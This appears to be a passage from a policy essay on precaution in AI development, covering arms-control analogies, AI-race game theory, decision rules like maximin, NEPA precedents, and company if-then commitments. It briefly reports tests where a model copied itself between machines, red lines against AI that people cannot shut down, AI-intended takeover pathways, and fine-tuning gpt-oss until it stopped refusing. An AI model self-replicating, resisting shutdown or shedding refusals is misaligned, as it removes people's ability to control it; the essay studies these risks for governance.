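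Later governments reversed far more than the negotiators of 1972 would have expected. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with each side's inspectors watching the other. According to US government figures, the country's nuclear stockpile fell 88%, from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023. Governments even partly reversed the deployment of MIRVs. By 2014 the United States had reduced each of its land-based missiles to a single warhead, although the 1993 treaty that would have required this never came into force, and Russia kept several warheads on many of its own.

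These reversals happened despite heavy spending and despite the laboratories and factories that depended on the arms race. Fear of the rival declined first, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and inspectors could then verify that both sides were complying with their agreements. But the reversals took decades, and they can be undone. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and it could put extra warheads back on its land-based missiles.

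For AI, this suggests that governments have a better chance of reversing a build-up of equipment than of undoing what people have learned. Data centres are large, and inspectors could count the chips in them, much as they counted missiles. Model weights and training methods are harder to count, like the warheads inside a MIRV. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is not easy to count, and that people often misjudge what it can do.

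Cheating on an AI agreement may also matter sooner than cheating on a missile treaty, because a single hidden training run might change the balance of power within months. Gan mentions a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify the START missile treaty, which distinguished between collecting information, deciding whether a violation was significant and having countermeasures ready in time. A country with thousands of warheads could take its time over all three, because a few dozen hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance.

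Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI the less favourable case on most of them. The comparison is qualitative, and Dasdan calls the accompanying severity index heuristic. But the difficulty of counting and the short time for a response both support the conclusion.

### Would countries gain by stopping?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual argument that a moratorium is impossible because each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In its model, two states can each race towards artificial superintelligence or pause. Losing control would harm both, and that harm can be greater than the benefit of winning. The model puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers.

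In a simplified version, a safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −*C*. If the rival pauses, a state that races has an 85% chance of a safe victory and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If pausing leaves each side an even chance of a safe victory, it is worth 0.5. Pausing is then better when *C* is above about 2.3. So if the rival pauses, even a purely selfish state should want to pause too if it thinks that losing control of superintelligence would be more than two or three times as bad as victory would be good.

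The full model also allows for one state being ahead and for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. It produces four situations:

- When catastrophe looks bad enough, both states pause.
- When it looks mild compared with the rival's victory, both race, especially if they are nearly level.
- In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to keep it, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case.
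- Sometimes the leader pauses out of caution while the state behind sees a chance to overtake, and races.

Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence favours pausing, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They argue that it is growing because governments act on the danger they perceive, which is rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, including a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows that a moratorium could be popular, but it is much weaker evidence of how much danger the American or Chinese government perceives, which the model depends on.

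The last situation on the list is also a problem for their conclusion. A leader that pauses out of fear helps a less frightened rival, and self-interest then leads the rival to keep racing alone. This can be avoided only if the state that is behind is worried too.

The other reason to doubt the race is that China may not have joined it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a story about a race with China has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence first, and Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In their view, China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They want the United States to work on safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that does not yet fully exist.

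They list three dangers in racing. The United States might lose. The race might lead to war, because each side would fear the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Both countries might lose control of the AI. Doing what the commission wants would also create a large institution with a stake in continuing, and Livermore suggests that such a body could outlast the reasons for setting it up.

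There is also evidence against them. Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. Z.ai and Moonshot have published models only months behind the best American ones. Chinese companies are plainly competing hard, but they can compete for customers without their government having decided to reach superintelligence first, and an agreement between states would depend mostly on the government.

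If the risk is in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, American officials who wrongly believed that China was certain to race would race themselves, and Chinese officials would then have good reason to do the same, leaving both countries worse off. A country could also slow down because it wrongly expected the other to do so, and lose some of its lead. In the model's example with two firms, a leader that slows down alone ends up only 1.5% worse off, while failing to slow down together leaves both firms about 14% worse off. Nobody knows whether the real losses would be in similar proportion.

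## Should precaution attach to the step or to the final outcome?

A government that wants to be careful about AI can forbid whatever seems too likely to cause a catastrophe. Or it can require special care before irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights or releasing an agent onto the internet, even if nobody can show how those steps would lead to catastrophe. Rules about the catastrophe seem more principled, because the catastrophe is what people want to avoid. Rules about steps are easier to apply, but their supporters have to explain why a step that does no immediate harm deserves any precaution.

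Maximin is a hard test for such an explanation because it ranks options only by their worst outcomes, and an irreversible step is usually not one of them.

### When Rawls and Gardiner allow maximin

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, did not think people should follow it in general. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions that Rawls had in mind:

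- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The person choosing cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

In 2006 another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, built a precautionary principle for environmental policy on these conditions. He imagined a choice between option A, which leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B, which leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million might well choose A, but someone with no idea of the chance would be foolhardy to risk it for an extra $50.

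Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, since otherwise any invented threat would justify precautions. Other philosophers set similar requirements, and Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls his the "anti-paranoia requirement".

AI arguably meets the condition about probabilities. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, while in the scenario that Gan borrows, the risk is 75% if development goes at full speed. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10% and 60% for the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years, and plainly thinks there is none. But he also thinks officials can usually give at least a range. If they know that a risk lies between 1% and 5%, they would have to ignore that knowledge to apply maximin.

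The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein points out that if avoiding a catastrophe costs a dollar, nobody needs a theory to justify paying it, and that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean giving up enormous gains in money, health and safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more loosely, allowing the gains to be large as long as the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it. This reading makes the condition easier to meet for human extinction, but it also makes the condition nearly redundant, because any outcome that bad would also meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes.

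### How a harmless step could count

The third condition is the hardest for a step to meet. The release of gpt-oss was not itself an outcome "one can hardly accept". It might lead to one years later, but so might almost any choice. If that possibility were enough, the condition would exclude almost nothing.

The best answer is probably that a step matters under maximin when it lowers the best result a developer can still guarantee. This is a reconstruction, not an argument that Rawls or Gardiner made. Suppose the developer chooses between whole plans, such as "host the model and switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous". Each plan has a security level, and the highest security level among the plans still open is the best result the developer can guarantee. If the developer could guarantee something bearable before the step and cannot afterwards, the step meets the third condition, even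 though nothing bad has happened yet.

Suppose that hosting a model instead of publishing it forgoes benefits worth 5, and that a catastrophe is a loss of 100. Before publication, the developer can guarantee −5 by hosting the model. After publication, every remaining plan could end at −100, even if it includes takedown notices. Publication therefore lowers the developer's security level, the best outcome it can guarantee, by 95.

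This also explains why irreversibility matters. A developer that could reliably recall the model would still have a bearable guarantee after the upload.

Suppose, though, that a laboratory has two completely reliable ways to shut down a dangerous system and dismantles one of them. The other still works, so the laboratory's guarantee stays the same, and under the reconstruction maximin gives no reason to object until somebody removes the last one. Most engineers would object much sooner, because they know that no shutdown method is completely reliable. But if both methods can fail, the laboratory's guarantee was already −100 before it dismantled anything, so maximin still gives no reason to object.

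### When the worst is already possible

The same problem arises when someone else can cause the catastrophe. In this table, publishing a model leads to catastrophe only if the model turns out to be dangerous, but a rival may be able to cause the same catastrophe whatever the developer does.

| Choice | Model is dangerous | Model is safe | Rival causes catastrophe anyway | Security level without the rival | Security level with the rival |
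|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | −100 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Keep it hosted | −5 | −5 | −100 | −5 | −100 |

Without the rival, a developer following maximin keeps the model hosted. With the rival, both choices have a worst outcome of −100, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either, even though publishing opens a second route to the catastrophe. The case with a rival is realistic, because anyone who thinks one laboratory's model could lead to disaster should probably think the same about its competitors' models.

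Maximin can count against precaution. The table assumes that a catastrophe makes the lost benefits irrelevant. If they still mattered, the value of hosting in the rival's column would be −105, and a developer following maximin would publish.

The encyclopedia describes a case like this from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might make no difference because the lake will die anyway. The lake's death counts as −12 and the iron's side effects as −5. Treating the lake could therefore end at −17, while doing nothing can end no lower than −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. This seems a strange choice, since the only scenario that counts against treatment is the one in which nothing can help.

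One alternative is *minimax regret*, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have. Treating the lake has a maximum regret of 5 and doing nothing has a maximum regret of 7, so the rule favours treatment. In the table above, the maximum regret is 5 for hosting and 95 for publishing, with or without the rival. But publishing would still have a maximum regret of 95 if the chance that the model is dangerous were one in a billion, so minimax regret needs something like Gardiner's realism requirement just as much as maximin does.

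A developer with a capable rival therefore still has to think about probabilities. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe whatever the developer does, and that if the rival doesn't cause it, publishing does with probability *x*. Publishing is worth −20 − 80*x* on average. Hosting is worth −20 − 4, because the developer loses 5 in the 80% of cases where the rival does no harm. Hosting is better when *x* is above 5%. This threshold would be the same without a rival, because the rival's 20% cancels out.

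A cautious developer could lower that threshold without going as far as maximin. Buchak (2019) defends such a rule in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. It gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would, but still gives good outcomes some weight. In one version, a chance *p* of doing better than the worst outcome counts as only *p*². Under that version, the developer should host the model when *x* is above about 2.5%, with or without the rival.

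Buchak thinks individuals may reasonably differ in how much risk they accept for themselves. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Her argument applies quite well to AI, because most of the people a release could endanger have no say in it.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives reasons to doubt that a purer precautionary principle would work where nobody can state probabilities or compare values, as some defenders of precaution have hoped. Under one formal version of the principle, people must reject whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe, and may choose either if the chances are equal. Stewart proves that this version conflicts with the very modest requirement that a lower chance of a bad result should be preferred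 to a higher one when all else is equal.

To see why, suppose two releases are equally likely to end in catastrophe, but one is more likely to do some good if there is no catastrophe. The principle allows either, but the modest requirement allows only the better one. Stewart's proof holds even if people can't compare every probability or every value. A defender could escape this proof by dropping the part about equal chances, but Stewart also extends a second impossibility result to a version without it.

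Delaying an irreversible step also has option value when there is a rival, as long as the rival doesn't act first. That option value, rather than maximin, is a reason for caution about steps even when the worst outcome is already possible.

### What makes steps good targets

It is easier to verify that a company has taken a step than to estimate the probability that the step will contribute to a catastrophe. Anyone could check whether OpenAI had uploaded gpt-oss, but two honest officials with the same evidence might disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe. If a rule depends on that estimate, the company and the regulator will spend their time arguing about it.

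Most of these steps also require someone to decide to take them, so a rule can require that person to stop and ask first. A catastrophe may not result from any one person's decision. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, which come from abrupt events, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it passes a critical threshold. Hundreds of companies might each contribute a little to an accumulative catastrophe without any of them choosing it.

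Another advantage of attaching precaution to the step is that it takes effect earlier. Kokotajlo's argument that influence can run out years before a takeover applies to rules as well as to careers. A law that punishes people for causing a catastrophe is useless if no courts are left to enforce it. Even a law triggered by clear signs of danger may take effect too late for officials to do much.

Finally, a regulator can judge a step without knowing exactly how AI might cause a catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of almost everyone into five pathways. In four of them somebody intends the killing (a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself), and in the fifth nobody does. Humanity has to avoid all five. A regulator that first had to work out which one was coming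 might never act, but even without knowing this, it can see that releasing a very capable model's weights would make several of them harder to block.

Attaching precaution to the step still requires some theory of how that step could lead to harm. Neither released model weights nor published cooking recipes can be recalled, and without such a theory a regulator couldn't explain why only the weights are a concern.

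### Four objections

A rule about steps can be justified as a tool for avoiding bad outcomes. One objection is that a step matters only because of what it may lead to, so precaution should attach to the outcome and treat the step as evidence. But driving fast also matters only because it may lead to a crash, and governments still set speed limits because a police officer can measure speed and can't measure the chance of a crash. A rule about steps will sometimes hold up a harmless one, as a strict rule about releasing weights would have held up gpt-oss. If a type of step proves to have no plausible connection with catastrophe, regulators should drop the rule.

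Critics can also object that almost any action is a step. Hiring an engineer, buying chips and giving a talk all change the future slightly, and none of them can be completely undone. A rule that covered them all would stop everything, which was Sunstein's complaint about the strong precautionary principle. A narrower rule could use the working definition of an irreversible step and cover only steps that remove an important option. Hiring an engineer or buying chips would not qualify, because a company can dismiss the engineer or sell the chips, but publishing the weights of a leading model would. No definition is likely to settle every borderline case, such as training a model slightly more capable than the last one.

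A more troubling objection is that people may recognise the decisive step only afterwards. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) compares accumulative AI risk with a financial crisis. For decades, deregulation allowed banks to hold less cash in reserve. Any bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a shock that the system would earlier have absorbed could bring it down. Nobody could have identified the decision that caused the collapse, and perhaps no single decision did.

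But a rule about steps covers every step of a certain type because nobody can tell which will be decisive, just as a bank inspector checks the reserves of banks that will never fail. For risks that build up across a whole system, Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the system as well. After the last financial crisis, central banks began running stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. She thinks researchers need to develop similar measures of how vulnerable society is to AI.

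Waiting for an accident to reveal the danger is a poor substitute for precaution. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify the ways humanity might survive powerful AI. They think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. They want people to be ready to make use of an accident, but they don't support causing one. Vredenburgh replies that when danger accumulates, there may be no useful accident until the system is already fragile. She adds that an official who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using its victims as a mere means to help others.

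Lastly, a precaution against one source of harm can push people towards another. Cappelen and colleagues note that if Europe alone banned AI development, the total danger would hardly change, because the United States and China would continue. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, Martimort and Guillouet (2020) repeat an example from energy policy, in which closing nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident would probably mean burning more fossil fuel.

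How serious this is depends on how much risk moves. Suppose there are two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, for a total of 19%. A rule that closes one route completely cuts the total to 10%, or to 15% if effort shifts to the other route and raises its risk to 15%. But if the rule only halves the risk on the first route, to 5%, and the other still rises to 15%, the total is slightly over 19%, so the rule hasn't reduced the overall risk.

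A half-effective rule against one step might well push developers onto another route. If restrictions on publishing weights led developers to build the same models in secret, officials would also lose much of the visibility that made the step attractive to regulate. Outcome-based rules can displace risk too, since forbidding risky projects in one country can drive them to another, so the objection doesn't favour those rules. It is a reason for regulators to look at all the main routes before closing one.

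### The dial that only turns up

Even a careful rule about steps can fail if it considers them one at a time. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can leave the dial alone or turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he seems to have a clear reason to take the money. But settings far apart feel different, and if he keeps going, he will end up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

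Each turn looks worth taking, but the whole series is a disaster by his own standards. He also understands the facts, because at the start of each week he can try any setting and then go back to the one he was on, so he knows exactly how setting 1,000 feels.

In *Time for caution*, Vredenburgh draws on Thoma (2022) to argue that what a precautionary principle forbids depends on how many choices it covers at once. Suppose a principle forbids anything that adds at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI release adds 0.5%. The principle would allow each release on its own, but after 100 of them the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 39%, so it would forbid the series as a whole. Vredenburgh doesn't think the principle itself can determine how many choices it should cover, and she expects politicians to apply it to one choice at a time because they have done so with climate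 change.

Özcan and colleagues' objection to the marginal-risk standard was of the same kind.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics but think an ideal version of the principle would avoid it. That version would count the effect of today's step on later choices, because each year of development builds AI deeper into society and makes the next year's development more likely. Suppose a release adds 0.5% risk directly but also raises by ten percentage points the chance that developers will make 50 more similar releases. Those 50 would add about 22% in total, so the first release adds about 2.2% indirectly, which puts it well over the 1% limit. Cappelen and colleagues add that the total risk must cross any limit at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when.

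This is a good reply in principle, but it replaces the direct risk of a release, which is already difficult to estimate, with something even harder to estimate. Predicting how much a release will encourage others, and how dangerous their releases will be, requires forecasting the whole industry.

### Is it rational to stop where you planned to?

Quinn's remedy was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson says he would accept £50,000 for an occasional ache in the arm, but admits that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. People choose targets like this all the time, such as eight hours of sleep or two degrees of global warming. Elson thinks they should keep to an agreed target even though it could have been a little higher or lower.

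AI rules also contain such thresholds. The American export rule of January 2025 set one at 10²⁶ calculations, although nothing special happens to a model at that point.

But suppose the man planned to stop at setting 200 and has now reached it. Setting 201 feels the same as 200 and comes with another $10,000. If being rational means doing whatever best satisfies one's preferences, it is hard to see why he should turn the money down merely because he had planned to stop, and the same reasoning would apply again at 201.

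Some philosophers doubt that the puzzle is real. If the pain from all 1,000 turns together outweighs $10 million for the man, then the pain from the average turn outweighs $10,000, so at least one turn must leave him worse off even if he can't feel which. This argument seems right for AI, because an extra 0.5% risk of catastrophe is real even if no test can detect it. But a developer who accepts the argument still doesn't know which release isn't worth its risk, so it has a practical reason to fix a limit in advance.

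Others accept the puzzle and revise the theory of rationality. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, base their solution on projects that have no definite moment of completion, such as keeping one's body reasonably free of pain. No single turn of the dial ruins this project, but someone who always turns the dial will fail at it, so a rational person has to stop somewhere before the end. White (2017) would judge the self-torturer by the plan it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted it. On this view, a company can't excuse itself by saying it never promised to stop.

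Philosophers also disagree about whether the man should make the first turn. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* contrasts two answers. *Possibilists* say he should turn the dial once, because he could then stop with $10,000 and no noticeable pain. *Actualists* say the choice depends on what he would in fact do next, so if he would carry on to 1,000, he should never start. Portmore rejects both, and argues that nobody can be obliged to make a turn that they could make only by responding badly to their reasons.

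The same disagreement is common in arguments about AI. A company that defends its next model by saying it can always stop later is reasoning like a possibilist. Cappelen and colleagues are closer to the actualists, because they take into account the later development that each step encourages. The actualist approach seems safer for policy, because governments have to deal with what companies will probably do, and companies that could have stopped have often carried on.

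Martimort and Guillouet use an economic model to work out more exactly when a limit fixed in advance is worth having. In the model, a technology brings steady benefits, but its use adds to a stock that can never shrink. An irreversible disaster may strike at any time, and it becomes more likely once the stock passes a tipping point. They define precaution as a cap on use that nobody can change for a set period.

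The cap is pointless if the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is or will notice immediately when they pass it, because they will still want to follow the best plan later. The cap can help only if they can't tell whether they have already passed the tipping point. They would then like to promise to keep future use low, but when the time comes they prefer to raise it, much as the self-torturer does at setting 200. Martimort and Guillouet find that a cap at the beginning is best when passing the tipping point early is unlikely, because people are then tempted to go too fast. They also find that avoiding the technology altogether is never best.

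AI seems closest to the case where the cap can help, because nobody can measure when people have begun to lose influence over the risk. But a fixed cap stays the same whatever people learn in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this problem by letting the regulator revise the limit as new information arrives, but it works only if the regulator resists the temptation that the cap was meant to remove.

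AI developers are worse off than the self-torturer in two ways. He can try setting 1,000 and then return to 0, whereas testing a model privately gives only a partial idea of what will happen once everyone has it. He also controls the dial alone, whereas several companies and governments can each gain by raising the risk from AI, and everyone is exposed to that risk. A company that stops early gives up further gains while the others keep raising the risk.

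## How have laws and company rules tried to act before the commitment?

American law has contained a rule about irreversible steps since 1970. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement about any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must include any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" the action would involve. Sunstein notes that courts have been strict about the timing and want agencies to prepare the statement before they make the commitments, while they can still take it into account.

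For a dam, acting before the commitment means acting before anyone pours concrete. The right moment is harder to find for a research programme, which may build very little for ten years while its spending gradually rules out the alternatives.

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission was developing a breeder reactor, which would turn common uranium into plutonium and so produce more fuel than it used. The Commission expected to spend over $2 billion of federal money on the programme, and predicted that by 2000 breeders would generate as much electricity as the whole country could in the early 1970s. A scientists' group sued after the Commission agreed to write a statement for each test plant but said that assessing the whole programme would mean looking "into the crystal ball".

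Judge J. Skelly Wright ruled for the scientists in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). He compared developing a technology to granting a licence, since both allow other people to build things that affect the environment. He also thought an environmental review would come too late if it started when the reactor was ready for sale, because by then the money invested in it "acts to compel" its use.

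*Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) lists the four questions the court asked to decide when a review is due. The last column of the table shows how they apply to model weights.

| The court's question | Breeder reactor in 1973 | Publishing a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is commercial use, and how soon? | The Commission wanted the reactor ready for industry by 1980 | People can use the model the same day |
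| How much does anyone know about the effects and the alternatives? | Enough to estimate the radioactive waste and the land needed to store it | Tests cover some dangers, but not what people will later learn to do with the model |
| How far are people making irretrievable commitments and closing off options? | About $100 million a year, partly at the expense of other energy research | Not at all until the upload, then completely |
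| How severe will the effects be? | Waste that stays harmful for hundreds of years | Apparently slight for gpt-oss, unknown for a much stronger model |

Wright found that all four answers supported requiring a statement immediately. The breeder programme's options narrowed gradually, so any date for the review was partly arbitrary, whereas a review of a model release has an obvious deadline, the upload of the weights.

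The Supreme Court soon rejected the four-question test. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), it ruled that judges could not use this kind of balancing to require a statement before an agency had made a proposal. That rule is easier to apply, but it lets an agency get further into a programme before anyone reviews it.

NEPA also requires agencies only to consider environmental effects before they commit, and leaves them free to make a bad decision afterwards. Wright mentions in a note that the scientists had not asked for the programme to stop during the review. Congress stopped funding the first demonstration breeder in 1983, largely because of its cost, despite the money already invested.

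Sunstein cites two later cases about officials who commit themselves too early. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the government agreed to support whaling by the Makah tribe in Washington State before studying the effects. An appeals court ordered a new study, because officials who have already promised a result are unlikely to study its effects with an open mind. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), about a cargo port on an island in Maine, another appeals court treated an uninformed decision as a harm in itself, because it is harder to change officials' minds later than to inform them at the start.

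A company needs no federal permission to publish model weights, so NEPA, which covers federal agency actions, normally doesn't apply. For most AI releases, the developer has therefore decided whether and when to hold a review.

### Staged release and if-then commitments

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February it announced the model but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce false news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full 1.5 billion weights in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is weak by current standards and the fears now look exaggerated, but the method was sensible. Although each stage was irreversible, the early ones were small, and OpenAI could learn from each before taking the next.

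OpenAI decided when to release each larger version, but it could not control when others released their own. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their version of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. Staged release also misses dangers that appear only in the largest version, since smaller ones may be too weak to reveal them.

By 2023 some companies wanted to say in advance what would make them stop. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready. Karnofsky calls that ability a *tripwire*.

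His main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such help. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not even keep the model.

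People can accept this rule whether they expect such a model next year or never, because it requires little more than testing until a model comes near the tripwire.

The rule is stricter for models with published weights. Anyone can remove their protections, so the developer could not publish a model with the tripwire ability at all. Karnofsky sees a case for this but leaves the question open. He thinks some risks might justify better protection of hosted models without being serious enough to justify giving up the benefits of open ones.

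The hardest part is finding out whether a model has the ability. Testers can't ask novices to build a real weapon, so they mostly use easier tasks. A model that fails questions any expert could answer probably cannot replace the expert, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. People may also find better prompts, tools or training methods after the tests. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the protections start when a model gets close to the tripwire. A company that hosts its model can widen the buffer later, but a company that publishes the weights cannot, so its buffer has to allow for all future improvements from the start.

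### What OpenAI tested before publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by trying to make some of those improvements first. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests until it almost never refused. The biology training included finding errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols, and the hacking training covered 264 contest challenges.

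The biology training helped, partly by stopping the refusals. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests but did worse on the rest, and it was worse than human experts at debugging protocols. The hacking training hardly helped. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

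The researchers did not alter rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" danger level in either field.

METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set biology thresholds internally in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders could therefore examine how OpenAI ran the tests but not what result would have stopped the release.

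The thresholds matter because the decision may have been closer than it sounds. METR points out that o3, the model used for comparison, had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, so the decision depended heavily on the fourth, which was about errors in protocols.

OpenAI also did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or what might happen if a better-funded group improved the model. For example, a biology start-up could heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate reasons and publish the result without consulting OpenAI. Testing one release also cannot prevent the gradual build-up that Özcan and colleagues warned about, a danger OpenAI's researchers acknowledge.

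### Thresholds for publishing and securing weights

Many large AI companies now have written policies with thresholds like these. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the policies as nested if-then commitments. A company might restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold and withhold it from the public if it crosses a higher one, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Nearly all the policies cover hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The company itself usually sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

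The rules for securing weights matter as much as the rules for publishing them, since a thief can release a model that its developer meant to keep private. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Karnofsky quotes, criminals should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights of models above a certain level, and governments should be able to do so only at significant expense. The commitment point comes earlier for theft than for publication, because somebody could steal a model as soon as it exists.

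These policies work best when tests clearly show that a model is far below a threshold, which is getting harder to show. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A company can still launch a hosted model in that case, because it can withdraw the model later. Before publishing weights, it seems wiser to treat "we cannot rule it out" as if the model had crossed the threshold. Applied strictly, though, this rule would eventually stop companies from publishing the weights of any strong model, including many harmless ones.

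### Red lines and forbidden ingredients

A company's policies do not bind its rivals. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that nobody may do with AI. The organisers' examples included building AI systems that can copy themselves without human permission or that people cannot shut down immediately. They left governments to choose the lines and how to enforce them. An agreement between states would need some way to detect violations.

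Amodei (2026) mentions two smaller steps by the White House in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Both could be useful, but as he describes them, neither forbids anything.

Technology can also cross a proposed red line while governments are still discussing it. Anyone can already download Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself between machines in Palisade's deliberately easy tests. Governments could still ban people from letting it spread, but a ban on creating such a model would come too late.

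One way to act early is to ban AI systems with traits that could lead to superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November the American magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise today's AI.

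The earlier a rule applies, the more harmless systems it restricts, because many systems with a precursor trait would never lead to superintelligence. Whether an early rule is justified depends on how much warning the later precursors would give. Lawmakers could wait for better evidence if superintelligence were still ten years away when the last precursor appeared, but not if it were a few months away.

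### Waiting before a model improves its successor

In November Casar called for a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Amodei wants to slow the same process without banning it. AI companies already use their models to write code and filter data for the next ones, and he thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor without human involvement. He rejects a general pause but proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait, and in this respect the proposal resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied.

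Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time the waits would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median results:

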